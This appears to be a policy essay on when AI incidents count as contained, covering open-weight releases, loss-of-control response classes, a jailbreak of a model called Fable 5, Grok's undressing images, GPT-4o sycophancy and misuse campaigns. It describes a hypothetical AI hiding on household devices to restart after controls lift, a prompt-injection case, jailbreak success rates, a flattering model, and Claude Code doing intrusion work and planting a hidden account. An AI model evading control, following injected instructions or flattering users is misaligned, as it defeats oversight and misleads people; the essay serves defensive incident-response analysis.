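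Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, reach the same conclusion, although some of them work for Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models. A developer can issue a corrected version, but it helps only where people choose to install it. If a model proves unacceptably dangerous after release, Tse and colleagues would rely on everyone else who handles it to respond. Sites that distribute models can control who downloads the files, and companies that run the model for others can check their customers and watch for misuse. The largest models also need a lot of computing power, which limits how many people can run or retrain them.

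People upload modified copies of a model, and the original restrictions on use don't reliably carry over to them. Researchers can put hidden marks in a model's weights to trace its descendants, but someone determined enough can defeat the marks. Each company can contain only the copies it runs, so nobody can contain all of them, and the developer can't see how many are left.

Open-weight models also limit how long a closed provider's barriers matter. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. The best open-weight models it tested performed like the leading closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again. If the gap stays about the same, a provider that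 blocks a dangerous hacking technique on its closed model gives defenders roughly half a year. UK AISI says it doesn't know whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026, and its results cover only hacking.

Some people want open-weight models because nobody can withdraw them. UK AISI counts it as a benefit that a provider can't change or withdraw a model its users depend on. The most important decision therefore comes before the developer publishes the weights. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights last. Until it published them, the company could still have withdrawn the model.

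After release, an honest status has to be specific about whose copies it covers. A developer might write:

> We have removed the faulty model from our own service and published a corrected version. Two download sites have taken down the old files, which people had downloaded about 400,000 times. We do not know how many copies are in use and cannot correct or withdraw them.

The developer could call the incident contained on its own service, but not overall. The remaining measures resemble point protection, in which a fire crew protects a few cabins without stopping the fire. Software companies can fix the flaws that a model is good at finding, and firms that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. These measures may prevent most of the harm, but a developer should report them as protection rather than containment, because the model is still spreading.

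### Containment and threat neutralization

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain an AI system that people no longer control. Containment may also fail if the system has gained significant control over resources before anyone notices.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, starts from that possibility and covers only catastrophic cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control would be impossible, a response plan is no use, so people have to prepare beforehand to keep control recoverable. Otherwise the response has two steps. Containment cuts off what the system needs to run, such as data centres, networks or electricity, as a control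 line cuts off a fire's fuel. Threat neutralization then removes the danger, as eradication does in cybersecurity.

The order matters because the containment measures may be the only thing stopping the system from spreading. If people reconnect the network while the system still exists, it can spread again.

Gruetzemacher also separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, nothing is trying to escape. For example, many trading agents might react to one another faster than people can step in. He recommends automatic cut-offs for these cases, like the circuit breakers that halt a stock market during a crash. They act quickly, and people can reset them after finding the problem. In an adversarial case, the AI system works against the response. People then need to escalate deliberately, with more senior approval at each step, and keep each measure in place until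 they have verified that lifting it is safe.

He grades the measures in three classes:

- **Class 0** measures stay within a single data centre or similar facility.
- **Class 1** measures restrict critical infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network.
- **Class 2** measures shut infrastructure down widely, including power, and could harm billions of people.

A class is justified roughly when the incident threatens as much damage as the measures would cause. The hypothetical health assistant falls well below the bottom of the scale, and much of the framework concerns events that nobody has yet had to manage. But the difference between containing a problem and removing it applies to small incidents too. A company that switches off a faulty agent has contained the problem, but the fault will probably recur if staff switch the agent back on unchanged.

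A watch period is also less reliable in the adversarial case. The 42-day wait after an Ebola outbreak works because a virus can't deliberately delay its return. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI system that hides pieces of itself on household devices, with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system once governments relax their measures. Forty-two days without activity would be weak evidence that such a system was gone, and announcing the end of the incident could trigger its restart.

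His framework doesn't cover how to detect an incident or verify that it has ended. He argues that a response should still work when detection and verification are poor. That is plausible for cutting a connection, since people can act on suspicion. It is much less convincing for restoring one, because his own rule for adversarial cases requires verification first. Responders also have to work out whether a case is adversarial, perhaps within minutes, and he acknowledges that he doesn't explain how.

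### Incidents that responders can't observe

Japan's AI Safety Institute, in *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), gives observation equal weight with control. Observability is how far people can follow a system's reasoning, internal state and data in real time. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of what it does. Together they give four situations:

| | People can control the system | People can't control the system |
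|---|---|---|
| **People can observe it** | Ideal: they can find the fault and stop only the affected part | Limited control: they can see the fault but can't intervene |
| **People can't observe it** | Limited observation: they can't find the cause, so they tend to shut down too much | Unmanaged: they can do neither |

In an ordinary computer network, responders can isolate a server or an account. Choosing what to isolate in an AI system is harder, because the model, its data and outside services all affect one another. The AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical call-centre assistant that looks up answers in a company's list of frequently asked questions. An attacker hides an instruction in the list, and the assistant starts telling callers that all returns are free. If staff can trace the answer to the altered list, they can switch to a backup and keep the service running. If they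 can't, they have to turn the assistant off, while the firms that built and adapted the model each insist that their part works normally.

The barrier could be equally narrow for an agent. Staff might cut its connection to one outside service, disable one module or stop it from writing to its memory.

An incident that nobody can observe can't properly be called contained, because people who don't know where the problem is can't tell whether they have surrounded it or whether it has got out. A lack of reports from such a system doesn't show containment, just as a lack of recorded Ebola cases doesn't show that a district is free of Ebola if nobody there is testing.

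People can switch off a system without understanding it, and a large enough barrier can make up for some ignorance, just as a fire crew that can't find the fire's edge through the smoke could cut its line several miles back. Once the call-centre assistant is off, it can't promise anyone else free returns. But switching a system off works only if staff know what left it beforehand. If an assistant only answers calls, staff can check the recordings. An agent with access to email, payments and other companies' systems may have started things that continue without it, so staff at least need a reliable record of everything it sent or changed.

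To avoid needless shutdowns, the AI Safety Institute proposes that another AI system infer the cause of an incident and choose the smallest part to stop. This would keep more of a business running, but stopping so little leaves little room for error. If the second system attributes the incident to the altered list when the attacker has also changed the assistant's memory, staff will isolate the wrong part and report success. The institute illustrates the idea with imagined scenarios and gives no test results. Monitoring AI systems after release is also an unsolved problem. NIST (2026) reports on three workshops on the subject, which produced a list of gaps and open questions and repeated calls for more guidance, including on how to monitor incidents.

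Until monitoring improves, a company that has switched off an agent but lacks a good record of its actions could report that the agent is off and that the scope of the incident is unknown. It could call the incident contained once it had checked the systems the agent could reach.

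## When a jailbreak counts as contained

The provider of a jailbroken model can switch the model off, or leave it running and block the technique. Anthropic did both with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and "contained" would have meant something different each time.

### Fable 5 from release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It also gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers on the public version were meant to keep that ability from people who would misuse it.

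Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would get through these safeguards, although testers had attacked them for thousands of hours without finding a universal one, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, had developed a jailbreak within hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. The security company 0DIN found that 11 jailbreaks it already knew about worked on the first day, according to Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*. A claim that jailbreaks of Fable 5 were contained would therefore have been false from the start, even though nobody had declared an incident yet.

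On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies had called officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon knew what the technique was, but nobody had established how serious the bypass was or who else had the technique, so the accurate status was "reported".

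The government and the company give conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. He wrote that the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says the company's first response was "this is not a real issue", while a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the matter. Another source on the company's side told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down and didn't explain the threat.

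That afternoon the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the directive required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the stated reason was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

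By about 10 p.m. the jailbreak was contained on Fable 5, because no customer could use the model. The model still had the weakness, so restoring access would have brought the jailbreak back. The scope was also uncertain. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the jailbreak, though the evidence for this was unclear. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations. If the suspicion was right, the withdrawal stopped the group from learning more, but the group still had what it had already learned.

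### The dispute over severity

On 12 June Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Its fuller account on 30 June was a little worse, because in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic added that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

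Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report when Anthropic shared it with her. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the code as scripts for testing repairs, which is ordinary defensive work. She also says the researchers had planted new flaws alongside the known ones, so Anthropic's first description of the report was incomplete.

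The government published no evidence of its own. The concern officials described to reporters had a lot to do with how capable the model was. One told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because none had passed the bar Mythos set. It seems that Anthropic was judging what the technique had produced, while officials were worried about what someone who got past the safeguards might reach next. Anthropic later reported that the technique hadn't exposed any ability unique to Mythos. If that is right, it would answer the officials' worry, but Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so almost nobody else could check.

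### From partial release to redeployment

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed off. Restoring the version with fewer safeguards first makes sense if the barrier is a list of trusted users rather than a classifier, but the jailbreak itself might have been no closer to a fix. The company had addressed the government's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), but it wasn't clear how.

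Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would end up with the wrong users. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols and report malicious activity. DW reports that the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. This is a vague rule for reopening the incident, and none of the three commitments is a test of whether the jailbreak still works.

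By 1 July, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. If the test results were sound, Anthropic could accurately have announced that day that the reported technique was contained on Fable 5. "Resolved" would have been too strong, since Anthropic expected people to find more jailbreaks. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* described the jailbreak as "now addressed", which could mean either "contained" or "resolved".

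### Two ways to rate a jailbreak

Anthropic and the officials had no agreed way to describe how bad the bypass was. After the redeployment Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to get a level:

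- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If this is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
- **Breadth** is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
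- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. It scores highest if the technique is already public.

Assessors may raise the resulting level but not lower it. They may raise it if a fix is unlikely soon, for example, but a working fix doesn't reduce the score on any axis. Two jailbreaks could therefore both be CJS-3 even if engineers blocked one last week and the other still works.

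The level can also fall without anyone stopping the jailbreak. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. In December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, this would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, though it works just as well, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Amazon's technique would presumably also be rated CJS-0 if other models really can do everything it got Fable 5 to do. That rating would conveniently support Anthropic's side of the argument, and the scale is Anthropic's own. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still sensible, and another laboratory that had the report could repeat the comparison.

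The CNAS proposal also has four axes. "Universality" is how many requests and subjects the jailbreak works on, "unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting material is, and "diffusion" is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. "Depth" is whether the jailbreak works for a single reply or lasts through a conversation or a long agent task, which matters for an attacker who needs the model's help for hours.

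Diffusion and discoverability come closest to measuring containment status, because they track how far a technique has spread or could spread. But a technique may be widely known and no longer work on any current model, or be secret and work on all of them. CNAS treats stopping the jailbreak separately, as a choice of response that ranges from a patch to cutting off public access. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed another rating system in November 2026, based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. All of these ratings would help a company decide which jailbreak to work on first, but it would still need another measure to report whether the work had succeeded.

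### What "over 99%" is a percentage of

Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocked "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. It said that in the rest, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic didn't publish the number of cases or explain how it chose them.

The figure's meaning depends on which cases were tested. They could be Amazon's own prompts run many times, new wordings of the same technique, or the technique applied to software not used in training the classifier. They could also be attempts by skilled testers who changed their approach every time the classifier stopped them. A classifier could easily block nearly all of the repeated prompts and far fewer of the skilled testers' attempts.

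A persistent attacker can still get past a classifier that truly blocks 99% of tries. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes 300 tries has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^300), and one who makes 69 tries has about a 50% chance. If the classifier blocked 99.9% of tries, 300 tries would give about a 26% chance, and it would take about 3,000 to reach 95%.

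In practice, tries usually aren't independent. Suppose that one wording in a hundred always works and the others never do, so the average block rate is still 99%. Someone who repeats a blocked wording 300 times gets nothing, while someone who finds the working one in a group chat succeeds immediately. The provider may also notice a long run of failed tries and close the account. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks.

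The same arithmetic shows how large a test needs to be. A company that makes 300 independent tries without a success can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. With only 30 such tries, it can be equally confident only that the rate is below 9.5%.

"Blocked" also needs a definition, because an attacker whose request is blocked may still get an answer. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same vulnerabilities. That is acceptable if the aim is to withhold only what Fable 5 can do and older models can't, but a reader could take "blocked" to mean that no model answered. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, before the withdrawal even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. Anthropic has promised to notify users when the switch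 happens, which should make outside checks easier.

### Jailbreaks that remained

A much broader test, first published in June 2026 and since revised, gives some idea of which jailbreaks remain possible after one technique is fixed. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used an AI model to attack Fable 5 automatically with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that the answer was harmful. Given the date, the Fable 5 figures probably describe its safeguards before the new classifier.

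Franco ran two types of attack in full on every model he compared. On Fable 5, 426 of 15,652 of these attempts succeeded, or 2.72%. The stronger type succeeded 5.0% of the time. Success also varied by category, with 0.28% of cybersecurity attempts succeeding, compared with 21.7% of those seeking misinformation. A company could truthfully quote any of these figures as the rate at which jailbreaks of Fable 5 succeed.

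The figure also depends on how many of the five judges must agree. Fable 5's rate would have been 4.45% if one judge's vote had been enough, and 0.82% if all five had needed to agree. Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the attempts. Among those it answered, the stronger attack succeeded 9.7% of the time, about the same as on Opus 4.8. So a model can do well on such a test by refusing often, which protects the public but also blocks more legitimate users.

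Franco's rates may be too low, because the judges saw only answers that an earlier automatic check had flagged. But he didn't model extra protections such as output filters and monitoring, which would make real attacks harder. His 2.72% doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of under 1%, because Anthropic tested a single technique and Franco tested general attacks on many subjects.

A later model, Fable 5.1, did worse on the same two types of attack, at 8.19%. Part of the difference may be because Franco attacked it with a newer AI model. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a fix carries over to its next release, and a notice that a jailbreak is contained should name the version it applies to.

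### Blocking a prompt, a method or a class

A company that has "blocked a jailbreak" may be making any of three claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

1. **This prompt is blocked.** The exact wording no longer works. Engineers can check by running it a few hundred times, but an attacker may need only to change some words.
2. **This method is blocked.** The technique no longer works however someone words it. To test this, people who haven't seen the classifier's training examples should write new versions and apply them to new requests.
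3. **This class of methods is blocked.** Related techniques fail too, including ones nobody had tried when engineers built the fix. Testers need to hold back some methods during training, and then invent others.

Suppose engineers know five related jailbreak methods, train a classifier on two of them and test it on all five. It blocks 99% of attempts with the two it was trained on, but 97%, 90% and 60% of attempts with the other three. The company can claim to have blocked the first two methods but not the whole class, even though the average across all five is 89%.

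Anthropic's claimed 99% applies to one method. The classifier may also work against other methods of obtaining the behaviour in the report, because Anthropic trained it to recognise that behaviour. But it now flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Moussouris had argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's result suggests that a company can block much of it, but her warning about the effect on defenders was fair.

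Companies may also want to loosen a classifier later to allow more harmless uses. Anthropic has already retrained the one that screens Fable 5's biology requests for this reason, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains. It checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful requests. A company that loosens a classifier should also rerun its old jailbreak tests, because the change may let a contained jailbreak work again.

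Defenders may be able to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point to methods for this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, where they disagree with Google's description of fixing jailbreaks as a long-term effort that involves several disciplines. They give no figures there, so it isn't clear how different a new jailbreak can be before such a defence misses it. Research by one of them also found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, all from combinations of simple public techniques. With that many, blocking prompts one at a time would achieve very little.

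A company can reasonably call a jailbreak "contained" on a single model once it has tested the method with new wordings. Calling it "controlled" should require evidence about the class of jailbreaks, from testers who adapt to the classifier, because attackers can be expected to adapt too.

### Who learns whether a fix works

Outsiders often can't check any of this. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to AI companies, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several of them. They found that, of the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report a jailbreak. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, both required researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's covered all jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", unless the company consented to disclosure. A researcher who had signed it would therefore need Anthropic's permission to say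 publicly that an old fix had stopped working.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period.

Developers also grade the reports they receive, often by criteria they don't publish. They like to advertise that their models survived outside testing, so they have a motive to grade a jailbreak as minor. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at many companies, found that developers disputed severity and set their own timetables for fixes.

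Fear of lawsuits may keep companies from giving some reports a status. A written record that a company knew about a jailbreak could later help someone prove negligence. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed what is now SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest liability as one possible reason for such silence, but an overstretched safety team could also cause it, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

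When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, it isn't clear that the non-disclosure agreements let the researcher warn the other companies. Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5 hacking jailbreaks lets anyone report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum also has an agreement under which its members can share such information, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use it.

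They would eventually give the job to an independent organisation, as happened in software security in 1988. It would warn every affected company at once, grade the jailbreak by a common standard and publish how long each company took to fix it. It could also keep a separate status for each model. If one company had blocked a method and three others hadn't, a single status of "contained" would mislead customers of the other three.

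## When a faulty product or a misuse campaign counts as contained

Testers can check a fix for a jailbreak by starting with the technique that exposed the flaw. A fix for a faulty product is harder to check because the harm comes from ordinary requests, often through several apps at once. Checking that misuse has been contained is harder still because the people responsible can switch to another company's model.

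### Grok's images

During December 2025, more and more users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Users replied to strangers' posts with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, covers 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal attire, most of them women.

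Grok had complied with plain requests, without being jailbroken. Elon Musk, who controls both X and Grok's maker, xAI, treated the episode as misuse. On 3 January he warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. That might deter some users, but Grok would still digitally undress strangers for anyone who asked.

The peak of 6,700 images an hour that Gomez and colleagues give is an average for one day in early January. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) traces it to a 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh. Oh counted images that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", which isn't quite the same as images made without consent. Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* reports a later estimate of three million images in 11 days, or about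 11,400 an hour. About 23,000 of the three million appeared to show children. Unless the two counts used very different definitions, Grok generated well over 6,700 images in its busiest hour.

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reports that critics called this "insulting" and "not effective". AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change. If those users kept making images at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78% without any change in what Grok would generate.

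X announced a broader fix on 14 January that would stop Grok from undressing real people in images, according to Kapoor (2026) in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The measures included blocking such requests in certain countries, among them the UK.

Outside testers found that by 13–14 January, fewer than 10% of the images from Grok's public account on X showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. The subscription rule could explain why the account produced fewer images, but probably not why this share fell so much, so X had presumably changed what the account would produce.

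Similar requests still worked elsewhere. TechSpot reports that The Verge, a technology news site, could still undress images of real women from the UK through X's own apps and websites. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the chatbot after the announcement. According to Malwarebytes, it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%), and for 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round five days later. With so few prompts, the difference could be chance. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts.

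### Announced, deployed and verified

An announced fix is only a statement by the company, but it gives outsiders something to test. A deployed fix is running in the product, and a company with several apps has to deploy it in each one. A fix is verified once someone outside the company has repeated the harmful request and counted how often it still succeeds.

On 14 January the British government claimed "vindication" based on an announcement. Ofcom, the communications regulator, called the announcement a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open, which was the better response. It was still publishing updates on the investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026).

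By early February, X could have reported that the problem had shrunk sharply on Grok's public account, but it couldn't have called the incident contained, because the chatbot was still producing sexualised images of people who, according to the prompts, hadn't consented. Even on the public account, nobody had established how many of the remaining images were harmful. AI Forensics' measure of minimal attire would count a consensual beach photograph but miss a picture edited to remove a Muslim woman's hijab, which the group itself gives as an example of abuse.

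Verification also depends on where people are allowed or obliged to look. As of January, the European Union's Digital Services Act covered X but not Grok's separate website and apps, where users were making much more explicit images. A regulator could have confirmed the fix on X but had no power under that law to check the website and apps. In December, as an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect, Vergnolle (2026) was still asking in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* whether Europe needed more rules or just had to enforce the ones it had.

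A verified fix can go out of date too. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a WIRED investigation that found explicit images of celebrities among Grok's public creations. xAI removed the links WIRED had found. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok. She was in effect asking for the problem to be "controlled", with a barrier that xAI couldn't quietly loosen once attention had moved on.

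None of this deals with images already in circulation. X's risk reports describe digital fingerprints that let the platform recognise known abusive images and block further copies. That can help contain a particular picture on X, but the person in it may also need other sites to remove copies.

### Restoring an earlier GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. This was an easier problem because OpenAI had a better version to go back to. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it started restoring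 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Sunday's change reduced the harm, and by about Tuesday the incident was contained. It wasn't resolved, because OpenAI was still trying to understand the cause on Friday 2 May. Its early view was that several changes had each looked beneficial but had a bad effect together. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) thought flattery was a problem across the industry and that fully fixing it would take bigger changes in how companies train models. The restored version therefore probably still flattered people, though less than the version it replaced.

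OpenAI described the earlier version as "more balanced", but the company's release checks had included no specific test for flattery, so it was relying largely on its own judgement. Still, people had already been using that version, so its faults were familiar, unlike those of a new filter written over a weekend.

Reverting to an earlier version would have helped less with Grok. The one-click editing feature launched only in late December, but xAI had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult images since August, and users were asking the public account to undress people before the feature arrived. X could have contained the problem by disabling all edits to photographs of people until outside testers had checked a fix, though users with harmless requests would have lost the feature for a while.

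### What to do before anyone knows the cause

OpenAI acted on Sunday and couldn't fully explain the fault by Friday. Brennen (2026) argues in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that this gap is normal. AI systems are so complicated that finding a cause can take weeks, so before deployment every system needs a "Short-Term Containment Plan" for what to do with it in the meantime. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies.

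In-Q-Tel analyzed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% involved no attacker. The true share could be lower because companies may not disclose attacks, but a plan written only for hackers would still miss many incidents.

For the invented health assistant, the plan might let the engineer on duty switch off answers to all questions about medicines without waiting for a manager, and direct users to a pharmacist's phone line. It would require staff to save the logs. It should also name the person who can switch the feature back on and the test it must pass first. Otherwise, staff may restore the feature as soon as complaints about its absence outnumber complaints about the bad advice.

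Brennen also wants an organisation's response policy to cover "surveillance vs. interdiction", which presumably means when to watch a failing system and when to stop it. Leaving the health assistant on would give engineers more examples of the fault, but each one could mean another person takes the wrong dose. Staff can decide this more sensibly before an incident than during one.

### What Anthropic's bans covered

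AI companies often report that they have "disrupted" a misuse campaign, which can mean much less than most readers would guess. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how its investigators work, defines the "Disrupt" step as banning the accounts involved to cut off access to Claude.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms, and divided the attacks into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

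Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. If the group didn't return under other names, the campaign was contained on Claude. But the bans couldn't remove the operators from networks they had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the operators had handed their access to other teams for longer-term use, and in one break-in Claude had created a hidden user account that could be used to get back in. The group's tools were mostly ordinary open-source software, which it could presumably connect to another model.

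The organisations the group had broken into still had to find hidden accounts, change stolen passwords and work out what data the group had taken. Anthropic didn't publish how many it had notified, or whether any had finished this work. People whose details were in the stolen databases depended on those organisations to warn them.

No single participant could have declared the whole campaign contained:

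| Who | What they can check | What they could report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accounts on Claude | The known accounts are closed, and it has or hasn't seen the group since |
| Another AI provider | Accounts on its own models | It has or hasn't found similar activity there |
| Each targeted organisation | Its own network | The intruders are out and the stolen passwords no longer work |
| National authorities | The group itself, as far as their intelligence reaches | The group is or isn't still operating |

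### A campaign that went ahead without ChatGPT

A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a rare view of what happens after an AI model refuses to help. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the operators had apparently gone ahead without its help. Other reports from this user mentioned Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the operators' own equipment, where no provider could cut off their access.

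OpenAI banned the account. The earlier refusal should have been the stronger barrier because it came before the campaign began, but even the refusal didn't stop the campaign.

The campaign had little visible effect, for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The user reported that social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. OpenAI searched other websites for the campaign's posts, and the ones it found had hardly any readers. OpenAI's own logs would not have shown how many people the campaign reached.

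The user also described flooding X with false complaints about a Chinese dissident, Hui Bo. X was restricting Hui's account as of 29 November, though OpenAI couldn't confirm the cause. Banning the user from ChatGPT does not lift that restriction.

Banned operators often try again. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic banned the accounts but said it expected the people behind them to open more. It still counts every case in the report as disrupted. Anthropic found a separate operation in Kenya through a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's own service.

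Banning a scammer's account may help victims very little. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for fake romances, fake investments and fake police fines. The network may have had hundreds of targets, and some apparently lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI doesn't know the total losses. OpenAI banned the accounts, passed information to other companies and the authorities, and made it harder for the scammers to return. But the scammers still had their victims' phone numbers, so a victim who believed in an online partner could have sent more money the next day. WhatsApp, which had given OpenAI its first lead, was probably better placed to warn people.

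A provider should therefore limit "contained" to its own service. This may make containment too easy to claim, since any company can close some accounts and announce success. The claim would be more useful if the provider also reported whether the operators have tried to return and whether anyone has told the people they harmed. It can report both without claiming to know what is happening on someone else's model.

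### Harms without a last case

Standing conditions, such as psychological harm from talking to chatbots, can't be contained in this sense because they have no first or last case. They differ from what the OECD calls a hazard because the harm is already happening.

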